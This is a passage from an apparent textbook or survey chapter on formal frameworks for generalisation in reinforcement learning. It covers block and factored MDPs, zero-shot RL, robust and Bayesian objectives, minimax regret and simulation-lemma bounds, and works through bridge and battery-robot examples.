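Block MDPs cover the opposite case, where the underlying process stays the same and its appearance changes. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced them to study exploration in a single environment. A finite set of hidden states, called latent states, produces a possibly infinite set of observations. Each observation can come from only one latent state, so a function called a perfect decoder can recover the state from the observation. A maze where the same view appears in several places is therefore not a block MDP.

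Suppose the can-collecting robot reads its battery level from photographs of a dial. No two photographs are identical, but there are only two latent states, high and low. Once the robot can decode the photographs, it faces the two-state MDP from before. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, with a good decoder, guarantees for small MDPs apply with the number of latent states in place of the number of observations.

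In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to a family of environments that share latent states, actions, transitions and rewards. Each environment has its own function from latent states to observations. Any observation that occurs in two environments must come from the same latent state in both. For example, a replacement dial may have a new colour, but its "low" must not look exactly like the old dial's "high".

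In Zhang and colleagues' formalisation, as with Xing and colleagues' domain-general features, the underlying transitions and rewards are exactly equal, however much the observations differ. Zhang and colleagues define this equality using bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading into each group of equivalent states. For a dishwashing robot, two views of a kitchen with the same dirty dishes but different wallpaper are equivalent. Bisimulation requires an exact match, so the source and target in the bridge example do not satisfy it, however slight the change in the bridge.

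A decoder can exist without the agent having a way to find it. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become arbitrarily difficult if the environments have no observations in common, as with rendered and real camera images. The rule about shared observations then holds trivially, and decoding one environment's images correctly does not constrain how the agent decodes another's. Zhang and colleagues focus on observations that overlap in a structured way, such as a list containing both the true state variables and irrelevant ones.

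### Factored MDPs

In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on the action and on only some of the current variables, called its parents:

T(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | parents of s′₁, a) × … × P(s′ₙ | parents of s′ₙ, a).

Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, so a full transition table has about a million entries for each action. If every variable has two parents, each variable needs four probabilities, one for each combination of its parents' values, so 40 per action are enough. The rewards can likewise be a sum of separate terms for each variable.

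With a factored MDP, we can specify which part of an environment has changed. If one variable follows a new rule in the target, the agent can keep what it learned about the others. We can also define clearly what counts as a new combination of familiar parts. Kirk and colleagues point out that any contextual MDP is trivially a factored one, with the context as one factor and the rest of the state as the other, and that a finer division should allow better guarantees if a method uses it. A policy that treats the whole state as one undivided input does not gain this benefit.

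Zhang and colleagues prove which variables an agent can ignore when its observations list the variables separately. The agent must keep the variables that determine the reward, and any variable that influences a kept variable at the next step. In the pole-balancing task, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs the two velocities because they affect the next position and angle. Wallpaper influences none of these variables, so the agent can ignore it.

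### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

The similar-sounding term "zero-shot reinforcement learning" refers to a family in which only the rewards vary. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines this family as a set of MDPs with the same states, actions, transitions, starting states and discount factor. During training, the agent either sees no rewards or practises on arbitrary rewards that carry no information about the test tasks. At test time, it receives a reward function and must produce a good policy for it without fine-tuning, planning or substantial computation.

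The successor representation is the simplest example of how this can work. It records the expected discounted number of visits to each state under a policy. If the can-collecting robot starts with a full battery and follows the policy "search when high, recharge when low" with γ = 0.9, these numbers are 8.47 for the high state and 1.53 for the low state. Multiplying them by the rewards of 2 for searching and 0 for recharging gives the earlier value of 16.9. If a new owner changes the rewards to 5 for searching and −4 for recharging, the same policy is worth 5 × 8.47 − 4 × 1.53 ≈ 36.3, which the robot can calculate without new experience.

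This evaluates one policy but does not find the best one. A system can store the visit counts of many policies and pick the one with the highest value for the new reward, but the search takes longer as the number of policies grows. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", under which the computation needed to obtain a policy must not depend on how many policies the system has stored. One way to meet it is to train a value function that takes a description of the reward as an extra input. They leave open whether slower searches also count as zero-shot, so whether a method qualifies can be a matter of degree.

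In zero-shot policy transfer, by contrast, the agent need not be told about a new reward or any other change. The dynamics may also differ at test time, whereas in zero-shot reinforcement learning they stay the same. If they changed, the stored visit counts could be wrong. Kirk and colleagues also place no restriction on planning at test time, so an agent that plans with a learned model can meet their definition but not Di Ventura and colleagues'. Formally, one can write zero-shot reinforcement learning as a contextual MDP whose context is the reward function and is visible at test time, but good results in it are not evidence that a policy will work when the dynamics change.

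### Can one policy be optimal everywhere?

Irpan and Song propose a condition that any benchmark for generalisation should meet, the principle of unchanged optimality: there should be a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. They argue that supervised learning meets the corresponding condition automatically, since a picture has one correct label and a perfect classifier is right about every picture at once. (This assumes that the domains agree on the labels, which the two groups of email users did not do for newsletters.)

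Hidden changes in dynamics can violate the principle. In many MuJoCo tasks, the agent observes the positions and velocities of a robot's joints but not the strength of gravity. If the best action differs between strong and weak gravity, a policy that uses only the current observation cannot choose the best action in both.

The bridge example violates it too. The agent faces the same choice in both environments, but the bridge is best in the source and the detour is best in the target. If the two environments are equally likely, the bridge has the higher average return, 7.25 against 7, but its target regret is 2. Choosing the detour removes that regret but lowers the source return by 2.5. If a sign at the start showed which environment the agent was in, the agent could take the bridge in the source and the detour in the target. This policy is optimal in both environments, with returns of 9.5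 and 7 and an average of 8.25.

The remedy, as Irpan (2019) puts it in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, is to let the policy observe any change in the dynamics. But a sign only ensures that a suitable policy exists. An agent trained only in the source sees only the source's sign, so it can't learn from training that the other sign indicates a weak bridge.

Irpan and Song also suggest giving the policy its history of states and actions, from which it can infer the hidden parameter. Suppose the agent makes the same choice many times in one episode. After one failed crossing, the odds are 10 to 1 that the agent is in the target, because a crossing fails with probability 0.5 there and 0.05 in the source. The bridge's expected reward falls to 5.4, so the agent should switch to the detour. It has still made one bad choice in the target, so using the history repairs the violation only approximately.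 Hallak and colleagues found the same problem in their setting. The agent incurs some loss in each new episode until it has identified the context, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

A block MDP family satisfies the principle because one policy can decode any observation and act on the latent state. Some hidden-parameter MDPs satisfy it, such as the pole on the cart, but others don't, such as the acrobot. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, it generally holds only because the agent receives the reward function. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2021) use a similar idea as a training goal in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. They look for a representation on which one rule for choosing actions is optimal in all the training environments. If no policy is optimal in all of them, no such representation exists.

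Even when a universally optimal policy exists, training may not find it. Ndir and colleagues compared the total reward over training of agents that could see the context and agents that could not. In a task where a car must climb a hill with varying engine power, the agents that could see the power scored 1,104,599 and the others 1,722. With a four-legged walking robot whose torso varied in mass, the agents that could see the mass did worse, scoring −20,673 against the others' 57,552. The extra input cannot have lowered the best achievable return, because a policy can ignore it, so the loss must have come from the learning process.

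Irpan and Song concede that a policy with the best average return may be good enough in practice even if it is not optimal in each environment. Their principle is best used to interpret poor scores. If no policy could have been optimal in every environment, some of the shortfall is due to missing information rather than a failure to generalise.

| Formalisation | What may vary | What the agent is told | What is maximised |
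|---|---|---|---|
| Source and target pair | observations freely, transitions and rewards slightly | nothing about the target, in the zero-shot version | target return |
| Zero-shot policy transfer | anything except the actions | the context, or nothing | average return over test contexts |
| Hidden-parameter MDP (2013 version) | transitions, through a few parameters | that a new task has begun, but not its parameters | return in the new task, with learning allowed |
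| Block MDP family | observations | nothing beyond observations that identify the latent state | return in every environment of the family |
| Factored MDP | individual variables and their rules | the values of the variables | return, with no separate test objective |
| Zero-shot reinforcement learning | rewards | the new reward function | average return over test rewards |

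## Formalisations in which the target is uncertain

A designer often has to choose a policy without knowing the target exactly. They may know, for example, that a real motor is weaker than the simulated one, but not by how much. Robust MDPs represent this uncertainty as a set of possible environments, while Bayesian formulations also give each environment a probability.

### Robust MDPs

The best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in practice are often inaccurate estimates, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single transition function T with a set U of plausible ones, the uncertainty set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, defines a policy's value as its lowest expected return over the set, and looks for the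 policy that makes this as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over T in U of J_T(π) ],

where J_T(π) is the expected return of π when the transitions follow T. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. The designer picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", then picks the transition function that is worst for it.

U might contain every transition function within a certain distance of the source's. If the target's transition function is in U, and the target has the same rewards and starting states as the source, then the target return is at least the worst-case return. This holds without any data from the target.

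How useful the guarantee is depends on the choice of U. If U includes every probability from 0.5 to 0.95 that the bridge holds, the bridge's worst-case return is 5 and the robust policy takes the detour. Narrowing the range to 0.75 to 0.95 raises the worst-case return to 7.5, and the robust policy takes the bridge.

When recordings of the real system exist, statistics can help set the range. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, use the set of all transition functions that make the recorded transitions sufficiently likely. Grand-Clément notes that if such a set has a 95% chance of containing the true function, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving the worst-case return calculated over the set. A zero-shot learner has no recordings of the target, so somebody has to guess the range.

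Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, also object that no ready-made uncertainty set is available when the simulator is learned from data. In their game, the learner chooses the simulator instead of the policy, and minimises the largest difference between real and simulated returns over all policies. In the bridge example, the policy that takes the bridge has the largest difference, 4.5, so the simulated bridge is the part to correct. This method requires data from the real environment, so it improves the source rather than preparing a policy for an unknown target.

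### Why the sets are separate for each state and action

Most robust MDPs have a separate set of next-state distributions, U(s, a), for every state and action. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity and describes it as a form of independence, because nature's choice for one state and action does not limit its choices for any other. It leads to a robust version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

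Suppose the can-collecting robot's chance of surviving a search on low charge is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. If the robot searches when its charge is high and recharges when it is low, the high state is worth about 16.95 and the low state 0.9 times that, or 15.25. A search on low charge is worth 2 + 0.9 × 15.25 ≈ 15.7 if the battery lasts and −3 + 0.9 × 16.95 ≈ 12.3 if it does not. In the worst case, the survival probability is 0.6 and the search is worth 14.3. Recharging is worth 15.25, so the robust policy recharges.

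Rectangularity keeps the calculation this simple in larger problems, because nature can minimise each state and action separately. Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate that robustness adds only a logarithmic factor to the computing time for their sets. If nature's choices constrain one another, the worst case for one state may rule out the worst case for another. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general algorithm. In the proof, the only reward is at the starting state, so nature does best by delaying the agent's next visit there. Nature can achieve the lowest conceivable return only if some tour visits every state exactly once before coming back to the start, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is a classic hard problem. *Revisiting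 Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

Rectangularity makes policies more cautious. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, two actions lead from a starting state, one to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward. Both states lead back to the start. Nature decides once which action is the good one. The agent can pick at random the first time, see where it ends up, and take the good action from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy has a worst-case return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory, which picks at random every time.

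If each action has its own uncertainty set, both actions can lead to the bad state at once. The worst-case return is then 0 for every policy, even though each of the two environments the designer had in mind has one good action.

An s-rectangular set avoids this by linking the actions within a state while still treating states separately. The best policy may then have to randomise, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). When each state and action has its own set, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

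*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that both kinds of set ignore factors that affect many states at once. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, one that holds with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.5 in wet weather, and another with these probabilities reversed. The chance of crossing both is 0.45 in either weather, but a rectangular set allows wet weather at the first bridge and dry weather at the second, which lowers the chance to 0.25. The same problem arises when a robot moves from simulation to a real floor. The friction may be unknown but roughly the same everywhere, while a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery where the robot turns and sticky where it pushes. A hidden-parameter MDP describes such a change better, but its sets are generally not rectangular, so the efficient method no longer applies.

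### Epistemic POMDPs

A robust MDP treats unlikely and likely possibilities alike. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) instead assigns probabilities to the environments consistent with what the agent saw in training.

The motivating example is a robot that feeds the otters in zoos. It can find their enclosure by reading a hand-drawn map or by looking through the windows of all the habitats, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps. Although every map shows where the otters are, limited training leaves the robot unsure how to read a new one, which affects its decisions as if the location were hidden.

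Ghosh and colleagues formalise uncertainty about the target as an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge). The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible MDP, and updates it on the training evidence D to get a posterior, P(M | D). Each episode takes place in a single MDP M, drawn from the posterior. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. Each M is a hypothesis about all the contexts, including those the agent never trained in.

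If the true MDP was drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy in the POMDP also has the highest expected test return. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The assumption about the prior is demanding, because a posterior built on a bad prior can lead to the wrong policy.

### Guessing a label with retries

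Ghosh and colleagues turned FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, into a guessing game to show how generalisation in reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning. The agent sees one picture per episode and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. A wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent must guess again, up to a limit of 20 guesses. Every possible MDP is fully observed, because the picture determines the label.

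A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures either guessed the label of a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

Suppose the training evidence leaves a 90% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 10% chance that it shows a coat. An agent with a single guess should say "shirt", as in ordinary classification. If the agent can instead keep guessing until it is right, up to 20 times, always saying "shirt" produces 20 wrong guesses when the picture shows a coat, an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Saying "shirt" first and "coat" if that fails reduces the average to 0.1. The agent must remember its first guess to do this, because the picture looks the same both times.

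An agent without memory can avoid getting stuck by choosing at random. If it picks the correct label with probability x on each try and has no limit on tries, it makes 1/x − 1 wrong guesses on average. It should therefore choose the probabilities that minimise 0.9/π(shirt) + 0.1/π(coat). Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. Since √0.9 is three times √0.1, the agent should say "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, which gives 0.6 wrong guesses on average. If it matched its beliefs instead, saying "shirt" 90% of the time and "coat" 10%, it would average 1 wrong guess.

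The difficulty arises even though the game satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. A perfect classifier would be optimal for every picture, but the agent cannot learn one from 10,000 examples, so it has to plan for its own mistakes.

A policy can be optimal in almost every plausible environment and still have a poor expected reward. Ghosh and colleagues consider an action that earns 1 per step in one environment and loses a large amount in another, while the alternative always earns 0. If the bad environment has a probability of 1% and the loss is 200, the risky action is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability halves the expected loss.

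The action with the highest expected reward across the possible environments may be suboptimal in every one of them. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two risky actions. The first action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Both have an expected reward of −0.5, so an agent without memory should take a third action that always earns 0, although in each environment one of the risky actions earns more. An agent that remembers its rewards could try a risky action once and infer from the reward which one to use afterwards.

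Many training methods include a bonus for unpredictable actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such methods can perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent is unsure about.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical approximation, LEEP, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. LEEP trains four policies on different random samples of the levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. On new levels, LEEP beat PPO, a standard training algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. The penalty contributed to the gain, since four policies trained without it beat PPO by less. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below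 that of the initial random policy, while LEEP's did not. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples are a crude approximation to a posterior.

### Bayes-adaptive MDPs and meta-learning

A POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if we replace the hidden part of the state with the agent's belief about it. When the hidden part is the identity of the environment, the result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its state space as the original one with an added belief about the dynamics. Each observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The optimal policy balances an action's immediate reward against the information it gives the agent for later decisions.

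In the bridge example, let q be the agent's belief that it is in the source. The bridge is then worth 9.5q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 4.5q, which is more than the detour's 7 when q exceeds 4/9. At q = 0.4 the bridge is worth 6.8, so an agent that chooses only once should take the detour.

An agent that makes the choice twice should start with the bridge. The first crossing succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. Success raises q to 0.56, which raises the bridge's expected reward to 7.5 for the second choice. Failure lowers q to 0.06, and the agent switches to the detour. The expected total is 6.8 + 0.68 × 7.5 + 0.32 × 7 ≈ 14.15, compared with 14 for taking the detour twice. The first crossing has an expected reward 0.2 lower than the detour's, but the information it provides raises the expected reward of the second choice by more than that.

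The epistemic POMDP has the same mathematical form but a different purpose. Ghosh and colleagues evaluate a policy on a single test episode, so exploration is worthwhile only if the agent gains more reward than it loses before that episode ends. Much of the earlier Bayesian work concerned an agent that keeps learning in one environment and has a long time to make up the reward it loses by exploring.

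Only the simplest problems can be solved exactly. Meta-learning approximates exact solutions for the rest by training an agent on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formulates the objective as the expected sum of rewards, with each reward averaged over the agent's current belief. The meta-learning method RL² trains a recurrent network whose memory comes to hold information about the task without explicitly representing a belief. *VariBAD* (2019) introduced a method that learns a compact description of the task and a measure of uncertainty about it.

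The distribution of training tasks takes the place of the prior. If an agent has practised only with bridges that hold 50% or 95% of the time and then encounters one that never holds, it can conclude by Bayes' rule only that the bridge is probably of the 50% type, even after repeated failures.

### Minimax regret

The same calculation that gives target regret gives a policy's regret in any other environment. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define a minimax-regret policy for a finite set of MDPs as one that minimises the largest regret over the set:

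min over π of [ max over M of (best return in M − J_M(π)) ].

Like the robust objective, minimax regret guards against a worst case without needing probabilities, but it compares each policy with the best return achievable in the same environment. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that this avoids the excessive caution of maximising worst-case return. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recommends minimax regret for uses such as medicine, where regulators need to examine a fixed policy in advance.

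The bridge has a regret of 2 in the target and 0 in the source. The detour has a regret of 0 in the target and 2.5 in the source. If the agent has to commit to one of them, the bridge is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

An agent can do better by randomising. If it takes the bridge with probability x and the detour otherwise, its regret is 2.5(1 − x) in the source and 2x in the target. Both equal 10/9, or about 1.11, when x = 5/9. No policy has a lower maximum regret. If the source has a probability of 4/9, the bridge and the detour each have an average regret of 10/9 and staying put has more, so every policy has a regret of at least 10/9 in at least one of the two environments.

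Worst-case return and maximum regret differ most when no policy can earn anything in one of the possible environments. Suppose a flood might cut off both routes. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so maximising it no longer favours the detour over staying put. The flood does not affect the minimax-regret choice, because every policy has zero regret if the flood happens.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option that the agent doesn't take can change which option it chooses. Suppose there is also a ferry that earns 12 in the target and nothing in the source. The maximum regret is then 7 for the bridge, 5 for the detour and 9.5 for the ferry. The best fixed choice changes from the bridge to the detour, even though their returns haven't changed.

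Computing a minimax-regret policy can also be difficult. Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies without memory. They study the case where the environment becomes known shortly before deployment, so the user can choose from several policies prepared in advance. On all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. In the bridge example, two policies reduce the regret to exactly zero.

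### The bridge example under each objective

In the table, the expected return assumes that the source and the target are equally likely.

| Policy | Source return | Target return | Expected return | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.5 | 5 | 7.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Detour | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Bridge with probability 5/9, otherwise detour | 8.39 | 5.89 | 7.14 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
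| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

The bridge has the highest expected return, the detour has the highest worst-case return, and the mixture has the lowest maximum regret. Which policy "generalises best" therefore depends on the objective. If the objective is expected return, it also depends on the belief, because the detour has the highest expected return when the probability of the source is below 4/9.

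The objectives can favour the same policy. For the can-collecting robot with an uncertain battery, search-and-recharge has both the higher worst-case return and the lower maximum regret. Its regret is less than 1 if the battery is good, while constant searching has a regret of more than 2 if the battery is bad. The objectives favour different options in the bridge example because each option has a substantial regret in one of the environments. In such cases, two studies can rank the same policies in opposite orders without either being wrong.

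## Theorems: how much return a policy can lose between source and target

Robust and Bayesian objectives require a set of possible targets, but theorems about one source and one target need only a measure of how much the two differ. This measure quantifies the "≈" in T_S ≈ T_T and R_S ≈ R_T. The best-known of these theorems uses the largest difference at any state.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose the source and target share their states, actions and discount factor γ, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no value exceeds V_max = 1/(1 − γ). Over all state-action pairs, let ε_R be the largest difference between the source and target in expected reward, and let ε_P be the largest L1 distance (twice the total variation distance) between their next-state distributions.

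The simulation lemma limits how much the value of one fixed policy can differ between two such MDPs. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration, where one MDP is the real environment and the other is the agent's estimate of it. The usual proof starts from the Bellman equation. Let R_S and R_T be the policy's expected rewards in the source and target, P_S and P_T its next-state probabilities, and V_S and V_T its values. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

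V_S(s) − V_T(s) = [R_S(s) − R_T(s)] + γ Σ [P_S(s′|s) − P_T(s′|s)] V_S(s′) + γ Σ P_T(s′|s) [V_S(s′) − V_T(s′)].

The difference in rewards is at most ε_R. The sum containing P_S − P_T is the effect of going to different states next. At most ε_P/2 of the probability moves from some states to others, and no two states differ in value by more than V_max, so this effect is at most γ ε_P V_max/2. What remains is γ times an average of the same value difference one step later. If Δ is the largest value difference at any state, then Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P V_max/2 + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

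Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P V_max/(2(1 − γ)).

Suppose the rewards are equal and ε_P = 0.02, so that at most 1% of the transition probability moves to different next states in the target. With γ = 0.9, the value can change by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

The argument gives the exact generalisation gap for the bridge example, which has only one decision. There, 45% of the probability moves from an outcome worth 10 to one worth 0, so the gap is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. The slack in the bound comes from repeating the argument over many steps.

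### The tight version

The recursion adds one percentage point to the probability that a run has diverged at each step, giving 1% after one step, 2% after two, and 200% after 200. It overcounts because a run that has already diverged cannot diverge again.

A coupling argument avoids this double counting. The policy runs in both MDPs, with random draws shared so that the two runs coincide as often as possible. They stay together at each step with probability at least 0.99, and so for t steps with probability at least 0.99^t. After 200 steps, the probability that they have separated is at most 87%. The runs earn the same reward while they are together, and their rewards differ by at most 1 per step afterwards. The expected returns therefore differ by at most the sum of γ^t (1 − 0.99^t) over all t, which for γ = 0.99 is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75.

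Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reach the same figure by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions. Their general bound is

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

| γ | Highest possible value | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

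(All rows have equal rewards and ε_P = 0.02.)

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of MDPs that attains this bound, so no better bound is possible from ε_R and ε_P alone. In one MDP, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it has probability ε_P/2 at each step of slipping into a state with reward 0, which it never leaves. Discounting by 0.99 is like having a 1% chance of ending the interaction at each step, and a 1% chance of slipping roughly doubles that rate, so the value falls by about half. The loss may be far smaller in environments where the agent can recover from a slip, but neither ε_R nor ε_P measures whether it can.

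ε_P is hard to check because it is a maximum over every state and action in the target. A zero-shot learner has no target data, and a learner with some data would need samples of every action in every state. For deterministic physics simulators, the lemma is useless even if ε_P is known exactly, because any change in an outcome, however slight, raises ε_P to its maximum of 2.

### From a change in value to target regret

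The simulation lemma compares one policy in two MDPs, whereas target regret compares two policies in one MDP. Let π_S be the optimal policy in the source and π_T the optimal policy in the target. The regret of π_S is

J_T(π_T) − J_T(π_S) = [J_T(π_T) − J_S(π_T)] + [J_S(π_T) − J_S(π_S)] + [J_S(π_S) − J_T(π_S)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher return than π_S in the source. Each outer bracket is the change in a single policy's return, so the regret is at most twice the largest such change. In the bridge example, the brackets are 0, −2.5 and 4.5, which add up to the regret of 2. The bound is 2 × 4.5 = 9. It is loose because the detour's return does not change and because the bridge's return was 2.5 higher than the detour's in the source.

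*Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bound by treating gains and losses separately. The regret is at most the largest loss in return for any policy between source and target, plus the largest gain for any policy. No policy gains in the bridge example, so this bound is 4.5.

The factor of two is nevertheless necessary in general. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent chooses repeatedly between actions A and B. A earns nothing and B earns 0.98 each time. Each action leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.99, and otherwise moves it permanently to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. In the source, A can lead to the good state and B to the bad one, while in the target these destinations are swapped. The rewards are the same in both MDPs, and ε_P is 0.02.

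| Policy | Source return | Target return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 49.7 | 0 |
| Always B | 49.2 | 99.0 |

An agent that trains perfectly in the source chooses A and has a target regret of 99.0, just below the limit of 2 × 49.75 = 99.5. A difference of 1% per step can therefore turn the best policy into the worst one. This happens only because the errors are permanent and the two policies were almost equally good in the source.

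The regret of a policy that adapts as it runs also depends on how it processes recent experience. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study robot policies that receive a summary of recent states and actions from an encoder network. They assume that the total variation distance between source and target transitions is small at every state and action. Under this assumption, they prove an upper bound on target regret that rises with the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the average summary responds to a change in the distribution of recent experience.

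However, a smaller bound on regret does not guarantee smaller regret. An encoder that gives the same summary for every history has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but a policy that relies on it cannot adapt. To address this, Xu and colleagues also train the encoder to spread its summaries out. The constant is a maximum over all pairs of policies and dynamics, so nobody can measure it from source data alone.

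### Weighting errors by how often they matter

One large difference at a state the policy never reaches is enough to make a bound based on maxima useless. When the can-collecting robot gets a better battery, only searching on low charge changes: its expected reward rises from 0 to 1.5 and its next-state distribution moves by 0.6 in L1 distance. With expected rewards between 0 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 20, the standard bound is 69 and the tight one is 18.6. The value of constant searching changes by at most 5.0, and that of search-and-recharge does not change at all. Cho and colleagues prove the general point by constructing environments where ε_P is 2, the maximum, but only at an unreachable state, so the policy's return is the same in all of them.

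Dann and colleagues instead weight the error at each state and action by the policy's discounted number of visits. For search-and-recharge, the changed action has weight 0, so the bound correctly gives 0. If the error comes from a dataset rather than from the policy's own visits, the bound needs a coverage constant κ, such that the policy's discounted visits to any state and action are at most κ times their frequency in the data. The value then changes by at most

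γ × V_max × κ × (average total variation distance in the data).

The main difficulty is now κ. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so κ is at least 100 when γ = 0.99, even if the dataset has exactly the right mix of situations. With κ = 100 and an average total variation distance of 0.01, the bound is again 99. If the policy visits any situation missing from the data, no finite κ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. The average error is easy to estimate from target data, but κ is harder to estimate because it depends on which situations untested policies would visit.

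For continuous states, Dann and colleagues replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves. Suppose each next position in the target is 1 mm off, and the expected value after a step changes by at most 0.01 per millimetre. With γ = 0.99, the loss is then at most 0.99 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99, whereas total variation would give no useful limit. The Wasserstein bound relies on values changing smoothly with position. Near the edge of a table, a 1 mm error can make a robot drop what it is holding, so the maximum change in value per millimetre becomes very large.

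### When only the rewards change

With identical transitions, ε_P is 0 and the simulation lemma's bound reduces to ε_R/(1 − γ). The regret of the source-optimal policy is then at most 2ε_R/(1 − γ). If the learner knows the new reward function, it can do better than keeping its old policy.

Successor features generalise the visit counts used to re-evaluate the can-collecting robot's policy for a new owner. Suppose the reward for a transition is a weighted sum of features, φ(s, a, s′)·w, where φ describes what happened and w lists what each feature is worth. A policy's successor features are its expected discounted totals of each feature. Weighting these totals by any w and adding them up gives the policy's value under the reward that w defines.

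Generalised policy improvement combines a library of stored policies. In each state, the agent calculates what every action would be worth under the new weights if it followed each stored policy afterwards, and takes the action with the highest figure. With exact totals, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that its regret is at most

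(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min over i of ‖w − w_i‖ + error),

where φ_max is the largest length of a feature vector, w_i are the weights for which stored policy i is optimal, and the error term covers mistakes in the stored totals. With one stored policy and exact totals, this is the factor-of-two argument again, because changing the weights by w − w_i changes no reward by more than φ_max × ‖w − w_i‖.

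The new owner changed the reward for searching from 2 to 5 and for recharging from 0 to −4. With one feature for each kind of outcome, the weights moved by √(3² + 4²) = 5. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 100, twice the highest possible value. From a full battery, the search-and-recharge policy is now worth 36.3 and the best policy, constant searching, is worth 41.0, so the regret is 4.7.

This result assumes that the features can express the new reward. That can be checked if the reward function is supplied, but a policy that receives no information about the change cannot use the method.

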